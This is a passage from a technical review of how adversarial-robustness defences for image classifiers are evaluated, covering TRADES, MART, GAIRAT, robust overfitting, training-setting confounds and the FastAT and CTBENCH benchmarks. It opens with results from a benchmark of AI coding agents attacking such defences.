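4. It got a full iterative attack to work on 11.

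That is a success rate of about 21%, the best of any model tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, did better on the exercises, breaking 18 of 24 compared with 13. On the research code it broke only 6 according to the text, or 9 according to a figure caption. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini did worse overall. Of the 51, 14 were broken by at least one agent.

Most of the failures had more to do with software than with the theory of attacks. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this old version doesn't have. Giving them a published paper that explained how to break the defence didn't significantly help, since an agent can't use an idea for an attack if it can't get the code running.

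Six of the thirteen defences from 2020 are in the benchmark, and the agents broke two of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of a k-Winners-Take-All network from 85.0% to 2.0%. This may not be comparable with AutoAttack's 18.50%, because Carlini, Rando and colleagues don't say how they trained the network, and even the original k-Winners-Take-All paper reported only about 13% without adversarial training. The agents also broke mixup inference. They failed on the other four, all of which hand-built attacks had broken. One of these was the loss by Pang and colleagues, for which no agent produced a working attack, although unmodified AutoAttack breaks it completely.

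No known attack can achieve a perfect score on this benchmark. Breaking a defence means cutting its clean accuracy by more than half. TRADES, one of the 51 entries, has a clean accuracy of 85.4%, so an attack would have to bring it below 42.7%, and the strongest published attacks leave it above 52%. A few other entries are also variants of adversarial training, and when an agent fails to break one of these, the reason may be that the defence is robust.

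The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so 21% is best read as a minimum for current models.

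## Rankings of TRADES, MART and GAIRAT under different attacks

TRADES, MART and GAIRAT are variants of adversarial training, and none of them collapses the way k-Winners-Take-All did. Large CIFAR-10 networks trained with each method keep more than 40% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the methods' ranking depends on the attack.

In *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023) trained the same large network with each method and attacked it at a budget of 0.031. The figures are averages over four seeds.

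| Method | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.17% | 54.45% | 55.17% | 51.90% |
| TRADES | 85.20% | 54.81% | 56.02% | 53.09% |
| MART | 84.59% | 56.45% | 54.52% | 51.21% |
| GAIRAT | 85.24% | 57.09% | 44.96% | 42.29% |

Under PGD, GAIRAT ranks first, followed by MART, TRADES and plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, TRADES ranks first, followed by plain adversarial training, MART and GAIRAT. GAIRAT is 2.6 points ahead of adversarial training under PGD but 9.6 points behind it under AutoAttack. Variation between random seeds can't explain this change, because the standard deviations are all about 0.3 points or less.

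Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on a slightly shallower network in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*. Like Fakorede and colleagues, they were promoting a rival to GAIRAT, and they found the same order under PGD. Under AutoAttack, they measured 53.40% for TRADES, 51.40% for MART, 48.46% for adversarial training and 40.30% for GAIRAT. TRADES is first and GAIRAT last in both papers, but MART and adversarial training swap places. The two teams' figures for adversarial training differ by more than three points, so neither paper's ranking of those two is very reliable.

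TRADES doesn't rank first on every dataset either. On Tiny ImageNet, Fakorede and colleagues measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 19.23% for MART, 18.06% for adversarial training, 16.81% for TRADES and 12.92% for GAIRAT.

### MART

The survey *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes the experiment behind MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training). MART's inventors trained a network with 10-step PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then repeated the training but left the other 13% of images unattacked, and robustness fell sharply. When they instead left an equal number of correctly classified images unattacked, robustness hardly changed. They concluded that training should concentrate on the images the network gets wrong.

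In the notation of *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), the loss for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MART}}=\mathrm{BCE}\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)+\gamma\,\big(1-f^{(y)}(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

where $f$ now gives probabilities, $f^{(y)}(x)$ is the probability of the correct class on the clean image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. TRADES in practice uses the same divergence and gives it the same weight for every image. MART multiplies it by one minus the network's confidence in the correct answer. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the factor is 0.1, and if it gives 0.2, the factor is 0.8, so the penalty counts eight times as much.

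The first term also differs from that of TRADES. It applies to the attacked image and adds a second part to the ordinary cross-entropy:

$$\mathrm{BCE}=-\log p_y-\log\big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k\big)$$

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct class of an attacked image. If one wrong class has 0.4, the second part adds 0.51 to the loss. If nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.5 equally, it adds only 0.06. MART therefore lowers the probability of the most likely wrong class in particular.

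Papers differ even on the recommended penalty weight for MART. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* gives γ = 6, citing the original MART paper, while Fakorede and colleagues used 5 and also credited MART's inventors.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods under more uniform conditions. They used one architecture, stopped training early for every method, and chose checkpoints on 1,024 validation images separate from the test set. They trained two networks for each setting and reported the one with the better validation score, but trained ten for the adversarial training baseline to measure the spread. In half of the experiments, they added 500,000 images from a larger collection, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier. The final test combined two attacks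 from AutoAttack with another strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

| Method | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, with extra images | Robust, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES beat adversarial training by about one point, both on CIFAR-10 alone and with the extra images. On CIFAR-10 alone, MART and TRADES differed by only two test images, but MART lost more clean accuracy. With the extra images, MART was 0.16 points behind adversarial training, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.25 that Gowal and colleagues found among their ten baseline networks.

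They also found that MART tends to mask gradients moderately against weak attacks. In the most extreme case, a much larger MART network trained with the extra images scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attacks. The best network in the same paper, which was the same size and also trained with the extra images, scored 65.88% under AutoAttack. It used TRADES and several other improvements, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two losses, but anyone who saw only the 71.08% would have thought the MART network was better.

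A related experiment suggests how a training method can make a network robust mainly to one attack. Gowal and colleagues ran adversarial training with the attacker maximising the Carlini–Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy. Under 40-step PGD on that same loss, the resulting network scored 54.72%, compared with 53.87% for an ordinary adversarially trained network. Under the stronger attacks, it scored 48.79%, compared with 50.80% for the ordinary network. The network had learned to resist the attack used in training, so testing it with a similar attack overstated its general robustness.

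### Weighting images by the number of PGD steps

GAIRAT gives some training images more weight than others. Jingfeng Zhang, Jianing Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* that even large networks lack the capacity to fit attacked versions of every image, so adversarial training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary, which an attacker can push across it most easily.

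To estimate the distance to the boundary, they count how many PGD steps it takes to get the image misclassified. Training already runs PGD on every image, so the count κ costs almost nothing. It is 0 for an image that the network gets wrong without any attack, and 10, the maximum $K$, for one that survives every step. The weight on the image's loss is

$$w=\frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2}$$

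With λ = 0, the setting behind their main results, the weights before normalisation are:

| Steps needed | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.99995 | 0.982 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.00005 |

An image that the network still classifies correctly after all ten attack steps gets about 1/22,000 of the weight of an image it misclassifies before the attack starts. The weights apply only after a burn-in period, the first 60 of 120 passes through the training data. After that, the images the network handles best have very little effect on training.

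In the published results, GAIRAT led adversarial training under 20-step PGD by about seven points at the last checkpoint (53.76% to 46.73%) and about six at the best checkpoint (57.81% to 51.96%). Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 100 steps and found that its results had levelled off. Extra steps had been enough to expose the problem in the logit pairing cases, but they did not do so here.

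### Multiplying the logits during the attack

A few months later, *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) presented a PGD attack that multiplies the network's logits by a constant before computing the loss. The attack cut the accuracy of a GAIRAT network trained only on CIFAR-10 from 55% to 44%. Adversarial training had its lowest accuracy without scaling, and both of its published scores under 20-step PGD, 46.73% and 51.96%, are higher than GAIRAT's 44%.

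Scaling the logits leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the direction of the attack. The cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, which the attack now computes from the scaled logits. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 2 and three wrong classes have 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Without scaling, the strongest wrong class gets only 51% of the total weight on wrong classes, and the rest goes to classes that are unlikely to overtake the correct one. With the logits multiplied by 10, the strongest wrong class gets 99%, so the attack concentrates on the decision boundary it is most likely to cross.

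The loss by Pang and colleagues produced logits so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanished, and an attacker had to shrink them. GAIRAT has the opposite problem, in that its logits are too small. The technical report attributes GAIRAT's weakness to its reweighting, which rescales the loss and biases the network towards certain images. The reweighting plausibly keeps the network's confidence low, because GAIRAT almost stops training on an image once it withstands ten attack steps, so little pushes the correct class's logit further ahead of the rest.

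The results of the other attacks fit this explanation. As the scaling factor grows, only the correct class and its strongest rival matter, so the cross-entropy attack turns into an attack on the Carlini–Wagner loss. In Fakorede and colleagues' table, switching PGD to that loss lowers GAIRAT's accuracy by 12 points but makes the attack slightly weaker against adversarial training. A black-box test would also have signalled a problem. GAIRAT's accuracy was 51.97% under Square Attack, five points lower than under 100-step PGD, while PGD was the stronger attack against the other three methods.

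GAIRAT still provides some defence. It kept 44% accuracy under the scaled attack and just over 40% under AutoAttack in both comparisons, where an ordinarily trained network would be at or near zero. But the reweighting made adversarial training less robust, the opposite of what the PGD scores suggested.

### The 59.64% figure and the response

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did publish an AutoAttack score of 59.64%, but it belongs to a different method, which they call GAIR-RST. It uses the TRADES loss, 500,000 extra images and two attacked copies of each image, one made with PGD and one with the Carlini–Wagner attack:

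$$\ell_{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\big\{w\,\ell_{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}),f(x)\big)+(1-w)\,\ell_{KL}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{CW}),f(x)\big)\big\}$$

The two weights always add up to one, so an image that survives ten steps of PGD no longer drops out of training. Its attacked copy comes from a second attack instead. GAIR-RST builds on an earlier method that has neither the weights nor the second attack. With the same extra images and the same size of network, that method scores 59.53%, which is 0.11 percentage points lower than GAIR-RST.

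The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that GAIRAT defends well against PGD but not equally well against every attack, and argues that training on one attack can't be expected to protect against all others. An appendix adds that the Carlini–Wagner attack reduces the accuracy of both GAIRAT and adversarial training to around 40%, and attributes this to the mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. But adversarial training has the same mismatch, and its accuracy didn't fall nearly as far in later measurements. On the same kind of network, a ResNet-18, Wang and colleagues measured 51.61% for adversarial training under the Carlini–Wagner attack and 39.86% for GAIRAT.

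Three of GAIRAT's authors also wrote that second paper, so it is the closest thing to a reply. It suggests that masked gradients probably explain GAIRAT's result and that the step count is a poor measure of distance to the decision boundary. In one example, PGD got stuck after about 14 steps and failed to cause a misclassification within its limit of 50, so the image was counted as safe. A version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded on the same image at about the step where PGD had got stuck. The count is also the same for every image that survives ten steps, including some close to the boundary.

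Their replacement, MAIL, sets the weight using the correct class's probability minus that of the strongest wrong class. This measure is continuous and doesn't depend on the path the attack takes. Applied to adversarial training, MAIL reached 58.86% accuracy under PGD and 47.10% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score was well above GAIRAT's 40.30% but below the 48.46% of unweighted adversarial training. Applied to TRADES, MAIL raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.40% to 53.90%.

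A better measure of distance therefore recovers only part of the lost robustness, which suggests that the reweighting itself is also a cause. The clearest evidence comes from Fakorede and colleagues. When they weighted images only by the network's lack of confidence on the clean version, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 51.58% to 54.50% under PGD but fell from 47.92% to 45.48% under AutoAttack. Their complete method also considers how much the attack changes the network's output. On the large network, it beat adversarial training by 5.4 points under PGD but by only 0.04 points under AutoAttack. Combined with TRADES, it kept a gain of 1.5 points.

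*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) offers an explanation that covers all of these methods. An image that resists the attack used in training may fall easily to another attack, so a method that has stopped training on that image leaves it vulnerable. The paper proposes shifting weight only between an image and its own attacked copies, so that no image is neglected altogether.

Both papers report the same scores and standard deviations for MAIL on the large network, but one lists a network of 32 layers and the other lists 34. Fakorede and colleagues probably copied these figures, which would weaken the comparison because that row wouldn't share the training settings used for the rest of their table.

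### Two TRADES runs that differ only in the seed

TRADES does best in most of the CIFAR-10 comparisons, but some runs can be bad even when the average is strong. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 twice on CIFAR-100, changing only the seed.

| | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.63% | 55.93% |
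| 10-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable run has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, but about half the robustness of the other run. A researcher who trained several networks and published the one with the best PGD score would choose the less robust one. The Square Attack result reveals the problem, because a black-box attack shouldn't reduce accuracy by 16 points more than a white-box attack does.

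To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. At a learning rate of 0.1, the number of unstable runs out of ten was:

| Penalty weight | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
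| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A lower learning rate also made runs more stable. At weight 3 and batch size 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none were at 0.01. At weight 6, only 2 of 50 runs were unstable across all the combinations of batch size and learning rate tested. Datasets with fewer classes also seem less prone to instability. On CIFAR-10 at batch size 256, one run in six was unstable at weight 1 and none were at weights 3 or 6.

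Zhang and colleagues recommend a weight of 6 for CIFAR-10, and researchers still use it. For example, *SORA* (2026), on a faster form of adversarial training, uses it in all its TRADES experiments. Most published TRADES baselines on CIFAR-10 are therefore probably sound. Li and colleagues' default setup also kept the learning rate constant, whereas most researchers lower it during training. When Li and colleagues lowered it, none of the three runs at weight 3 was unstable. They conclude that nobody should fully trust unmodified TRADES as a baseline for problems with several classes, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

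The danger is greater for someone who lowers the weight to gain clean accuracy, as the method is designed to allow. In the runs with a falling learning rate, lowering the weight from 6 to 1 raised clean accuracy from 55.72% to 62.73%. Accuracy fell from 24.40% to 4.82% under AutoAttack but only from 29.40% to 28.80% under PGD, so testing with PGD alone would miss most of the lost robustness.

### Detecting and repairing an unstable run

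PGD accuracy gives little sign of when a run goes wrong, so Li and colleagues track how well the attack has converged. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition or FOSC, comes from earlier work on adversarial training. For an attacked image $x^k$ after $k$ steps, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\ \nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle=\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\rVert_1-\big\langle x^k-x,\ \nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle$$

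This estimates how much more loss the attacker could gain, based on the gradient at the point where the attack stopped. Take a single pixel with a budget of 8 and a slope of 0.5. If the attack has already moved the pixel by 8 in the direction that increases the loss, the value is 0. If it has moved the pixel by only 2 in that direction, the pixel can move another 6, so the value is 6 × 0.5 = 3. On a smooth loss surface, most pixels end up at the edge of the budget, but on a jagged one the gradient keeps changing direction, so the pixels move back and forth and the value stays high.

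In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply around epoch 102, while PGD accuracy barely changed. At the same time, the gap between training accuracy on clean and attacked images collapsed. For a few epochs, accuracy was even higher on the attacked images, so the training attack was making images easier to classify.

Li and colleagues blame the way TRADES generates these images. Its attack moves the network's output on the attacked image away from its output on the clean one without using the label, and training then pulls the two outputs together. They argue that the network can satisfy this objective by making the loss surface too rugged for the attack to search effectively. To test this, they generated the training images with ordinary PGD, which uses the label, and kept the rest of the TRADES loss. The instability almost disappeared, and AutoAttack accuracy was 19.98%, about the same as in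 regular runs. Clean accuracy fell by about three points, to 50.26%.

That drawback may be specific to their setup. Gowal and colleagues had made the same substitution on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, which raised clean accuracy from 82.74% to 83.01% and robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76%. With the extra images, the substitution lowered robust accuracy by half a percentage point.

Li and colleagues prefer a repair that leaves the TRADES attack alone. Some unstable runs had recovered by themselves after an unusually large training step that briefly lowered clean accuracy, and the repair tries to provoke such a step:

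1. After each pass through the training data, compute FOSC on the validation images along with the usual PGD accuracy.
2. If FOSC is above a set threshold, don't save that checkpoint as the best one, however good its PGD score.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass, then carry on as normal.

They applied this to the seeds that had produced unstable runs. Average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, compared with 20.09% for regular runs, and accuracy under PGD fell from 27.63% to 24.50%. The extra computation is small, because validation already runs the attack. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that smooths the loss by disturbing the network's weights during training, didn't help, as all ten runs using it at weight 3 were unstable.

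The repair saves a researcher from having to restart a run, but it isn't needed to avoid publishing a false result. Running Square Attack on the chosen checkpoint would have exposed the unstable network in the two-seed comparison. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites the TRADES finding and describes gradient masking as a wider problem that is still evolving and that no single procedure covers for every kind of defence.

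## Training settings that were mistaken for better regularisers

If an attack always found an adversarial example when one existed, researchers could use it to measure every network's robust accuracy exactly. Their comparison tables could still mislead if they had trained the new method and its baselines differently.

### Robust overfitting

Extra adversarial training can make a network less robust to attacks on new images. Ordinary image classifiers rarely lose accuracy on new images this way, so people usually train them for as long as they can. For *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with 200 passes through the training data, dividing the learning rate (the size of each training step) by ten after 100 passes and again after 150. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after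 the first cut and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the network was still improving on attacked versions of its training images. They call this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried.

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
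| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The size of the ImageNet drop is uncertain, because robust accuracy there still varied a lot over the last five passes.

TRADES overfits too, but its released code stops after 76 passes, one pass after the learning rate falls. Rice and colleagues ran it to the end of the longer schedule and attacked both methods with the same version of PGD:

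| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

Adversarial training leads TRADES by 1.8 points if both use early stopping, and TRADES leads by 0.8 if neither does. But if only TRADES uses it, TRADES leads by 6.4 points, and a reader would naturally attribute that lead to its penalty. Under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, adversarial training with early stopping had 57.7% accuracy, slightly more than the 56.6% published for TRADES.

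Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping matches virtually all the recent gains over adversarial training, including those from TRADES, logit pairing, feature denoising and ME-Net. Their detailed evidence concerns TRADES, and weak attacks had inflated the results for logit pairing and ME-Net. Their comparison with TRADES also relies on PGD. When Gowal and colleagues stopped every method early and used stronger attacks, TRADES kept a lead of about one point. Early stopping therefore seems to account for most but not all of the published advantage of TRADES.

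The peak figures are also flawed, because Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its score on the test images. To check how much this mattered, they held back 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. On a ResNet-18, a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, only 0.2 percentage points below the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

They also tested whether other remedies for overfitting could replace early stopping. They tuned each one, trained the ResNet-18 to the end and averaged robust accuracy over the last five passes through the training data. Penalising the squares of the weights gave 44.8%, and penalising their absolute values gave 47.0%. Blanking out a patch of each training image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Adding 500,000 extra images gave 52.9%, though accuracy varied by several points from one pass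 to the next. None beat the 53.1% from early stopping alone. When they also kept the best checkpoint for each remedy, only the extra images made a large difference, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

### Weight decay and the settings of 21 papers

Early stopping didn't explain all the differences in robustness. TRADES had also stopped early, and Rice and colleagues' adversarially trained network was more robust than Mądry and colleagues' original even at the end of training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, went through the papers and code of 21 adversarial training methods and found that hardly any two used the same settings on CIFAR-10. Initial learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256 images and training lengths from 30 to 300 passes through the training data. Only TRADES and Rice and colleagues' method stopped training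 early.

One of the least conspicuous settings turned out to matter most. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, and authors often mention it only in passing. Nine of the papers set it to 0.0002, eight to 0.0005 and four to 0.0001. Pang and colleagues trained a large network with ordinary adversarial training at all three values:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
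|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

Changing the weight decay raises robust accuracy by 7.15 points under PGD and 5.76 under AutoAttack, far more than the few tenths of a point that usually separate two seeds. Clean accuracy changes by less than 0.3 points, so an author who tuned weight decay on clean accuracy would have little reason to choose the most robust setting.

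A low weight decay also makes the network overfit sooner, so the gain from using 0.0005 might have come only from delaying robust overfitting. To check, Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate much earlier for the two smaller values, just before overfitting began. Those networks reached the same clean accuracy as the one trained with 0.0005 but were still less robust.

Other settings matter less or affect the two accuracies differently. On a ResNet-18, replacing the usual optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) with Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. Gradually raising the learning rate at the start of training made hardly any difference.

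A weak attack can also fail to reveal that a training setting reduces robustness. Some methods cut short the PGD attack that generates their training images. When Pang and colleagues tried this on the ResNet-18, one version raised clean accuracy from 82.52% to 86.56%. Accuracy under 10-step PGD barely changed, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.51% to 46.04%.

### How released networks flatter or undersell a method

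Pang and colleagues then retrained TRADES. Its original code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the early-stopping paper used 0.0005 for adversarial training. The next table compares Pang and colleagues' results for the two methods on the same architecture, with the same budget and under AutoAttack.

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 48.72% | 52.19% |
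| TRADES | 50.94% | 53.83% |

When both methods use the same weight decay, TRADES leads adversarial training by 2.2 points at the lower value, which TRADES originally used, and by 1.6 at the higher value, which works better for both. When the values differ, TRADES trails by 1.3 points if it has the lower one and leads by 5.1 if it has the higher one. An author could publish any of these four results with a correctly run attack. The two methods may still differ in smaller ways, because Pang and colleagues built on each method's released code.

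Over five seeds at a budget of 0.031, the retrained TRADES averaged 54.28% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the network its inventors released. A larger version scored 54.39% at 8/255. This put TRADES above every other network without extra training data that Pang and colleagues list from the AutoAttack ranking, including several from papers that set out to improve on it. The comparison doesn't show that TRADES is the best of those methods, because nobody had retuned the others. Pang and colleagues put the gain from the higher weight decay at about 4 points, which matches the result for the larger network. The smaller network gained only 1.2 points over the released one.

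A released network's score therefore depends partly on its training settings, which can distort a comparison in either direction. TRADES looked too strong when it was stopped early and its competitor was trained to the end, and too weak when it was trained with low weight decay. Re-testing released networks with a better attack corrects neither problem. In Croce and Hein's re-test, for example, the network with the local linearity regulariser (LLR) scored 52.84% and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 44.04%, a gap of 8.8 points. Adversarial training with the higher weight decay reaches 52.19% on a network of broadly similar size, which leaves LLR only 0.65 points ahead. All three scores come from AutoAttack, so most of the 8.8-point gap probably came from how the baseline was trained rather than from the regulariser.

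### The FastAT Benchmark

The obvious remedy is to retrain every method in one codebase. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) did this for fast adversarial training, whose methods mostly replace the multi-step training attack with a single gradient step to save time. Comparisons in this family are particularly unreliable because a single-step method can fail suddenly. Within one pass through the data, robust accuracy under PGD can drop to almost nothing while accuracy under the single-step attack rises, sometimes above clean accuracy. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which a network slowly gets worse on new images under the same attack it trained against.

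*SORA* attributes the collapse to the fixed size of the training step. The network learns to lower the loss at the point where that step lands, but not for other perturbations within the budget. In one collapsed network, accuracy was high against a single step of 6/255 but low against a step of 2/255, even though a smaller step should do less damage.

The benchmark covers over twenty methods, all trained with the same optimiser, a weight decay of 0.0005, 100 passes through the data and no extra images. The network is a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant on Tiny ImageNet. Pan and Yao trained each method with three seeds and reported training time and memory as well as accuracy. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, with the standard deviation across seeds for AutoAttack.

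| Method | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.35% | 48.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 6,954 s |
| Adversarial training with weight averaging | 82.36% | 55.05% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 55.33% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 56.69% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 56.43% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 2,647 s |
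| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 2,121 s |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 50.74% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 2,943 s |

NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs at nearby points, LIET removes label information from the training attack, and FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradient information saved earlier in training. These are the three most robust fast methods on CIFAR-10, and only 0.21 points separate them.

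Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and tests that average instead of the final weights. It can be added to almost any method, and here it took only about a minute of extra training. It raised adversarial training's score by 6.16 points, about 29 times the gap between the first- and third-ranked fast methods. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods beat adversarial training when it is run without averaging, one of them by only 0.01 points, but none beats it when averaging is added.

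Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, yet they list adversarial training both with and without it. The memory figures suggest that the fast methods used it. Adversarial training needed 1.30 GB without averaging and 1.39 GB with it, and no fast method needed less than 1.39 GB. If so, the averaged version is the right baseline, and the best fast methods nearly match it in less than half the training time. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET took 11,463 seconds and scored 19.88%, while averaged adversarial training took 28,573 seconds and scored 19.77%. The difference in score is smaller than the spread across seeds.

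The benchmark's baseline without averaging is also suspiciously weak, at 44.33% under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues got 48.51% from adversarial training on a ResNet-18 with the same weight decay and no averaging. The learning-rate schedule may explain part of the gap, because the benchmark changes the rate gradually, and Rice and colleagues had found that gradual schedules reach a lower peak robust accuracy than one sudden cut. Much of the 6.16-point gain from averaging may therefore make up for an unsuitable schedule, since the result with averaging is only about two points above Pang and colleagues' 48.51%.

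### An average over three seeds that hides a collapse

ELLE (efficient local linearity regularisation) adds a penalty that keeps the loss nearly linear around each training image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% over three runs with a standard deviation of 25.27, most likely because two networks scored around 47% and the third around 3%. The average doesn't describe a typical network. A paper based on one run would probably have reported a respectable result, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of reporting a failure.

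*SORA* offers a possible reason. In a run that collapsed, its own warning measure and an older one began to fall about 50 training steps before accuracy under the single-step attack visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. The non-linearity measure that ELLE penalises reacted later. A penalty that responds only after the loss surface has started to become non-linear may act too late to prevent collapse. This evidence comes from one run, in a paper that promotes a competing measure.

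The same three ELLE networks averaged 50.74% under 10-step PGD, so the collapsed one must have scored fairly well under that attack. Two TRADES runs that differed only in their seed had shown the same pattern, and the one with the better PGD score was less robust. This is a problem for the benchmark because Pan and Yao chose every checkpoint by its accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images. It may have affected SSAT, which lost 14 points between PGD and AutoAttack, while averaged adversarial training lost less than 5. Some earlier ELLE and SSAT checkpoints might have done better, and a short black-box attack on the held-out images would have helped to find them.

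### Whether equal settings are fair settings

Giving every method the same settings removes the bias from unequal settings, but it can still favour the methods that benefit most from the shared ones. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing give no method an advantage because they applied both uniformly, but that follows only if every method benefits equally. They set label smoothing to 0.4, whereas Pang and colleagues found that adversarial training on a ResNet-18 did best under AutoAttack at 0.3, with 49.24%, compared with 48.83% at 0.4. If the best value differs between methods, an effect of similar size could reorder the top three fast methods, which are only 0.21 points apart.

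*SORA* points out that several fast methods avoid catastrophic overfitting only after extensive tuning for each dataset and network. ELLE, for instance, might be stable with a heavier penalty. But these methods are meant to save computation, and a long search for every new dataset removes much of that advantage. Failure under ordinary settings is therefore fair evidence against using a method in its current form, but weaker evidence against the idea behind it.

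*SORA* runs each baseline with the single best configuration from earlier work. This follows the inventors' intentions, but the best settings for one network or training schedule may be poor for another. Tuning each method separately in the new setup avoids this problem but takes far more computation.

Pan and Yao also have a stake in the benchmark's results, because they helped invent LIET and three other methods in it, all of which finish in the top half on CIFAR-10. They published the code and configuration files, so other researchers can check whether the settings favour those four methods.

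### Certified accuracy with retuned baselines

Unfair comparisons also occur in papers on certified training, which trains networks so that their robustness is easier to prove. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) found them when they retrained six of these methods for *CTBENCH*. Weak attacks can't explain these comparisons, because certified accuracy rests on proofs that no future attack can overturn. Researchers can therefore use it to study training settings without any doubt about the attack.

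The oldest of the six still in wide use is interval bound propagation (IBP), which follows a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2. The activation function ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so it turns this range into 0 to 2. If the output is 2 minus that value, it must also lie between 0 and 2, which proves that no allowed input makes it negative. IBP training lowers the worst loss that the ranges permit. The ranges are often wider than the values the network can really produce, so training restricts the network more than necessary, and newer methods try to loosen the restriction. MTL-IBP, for example, mixes the IBP loss with the loss on images attacked with PGD:

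$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\tau)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PGD}}+\tau\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}$$

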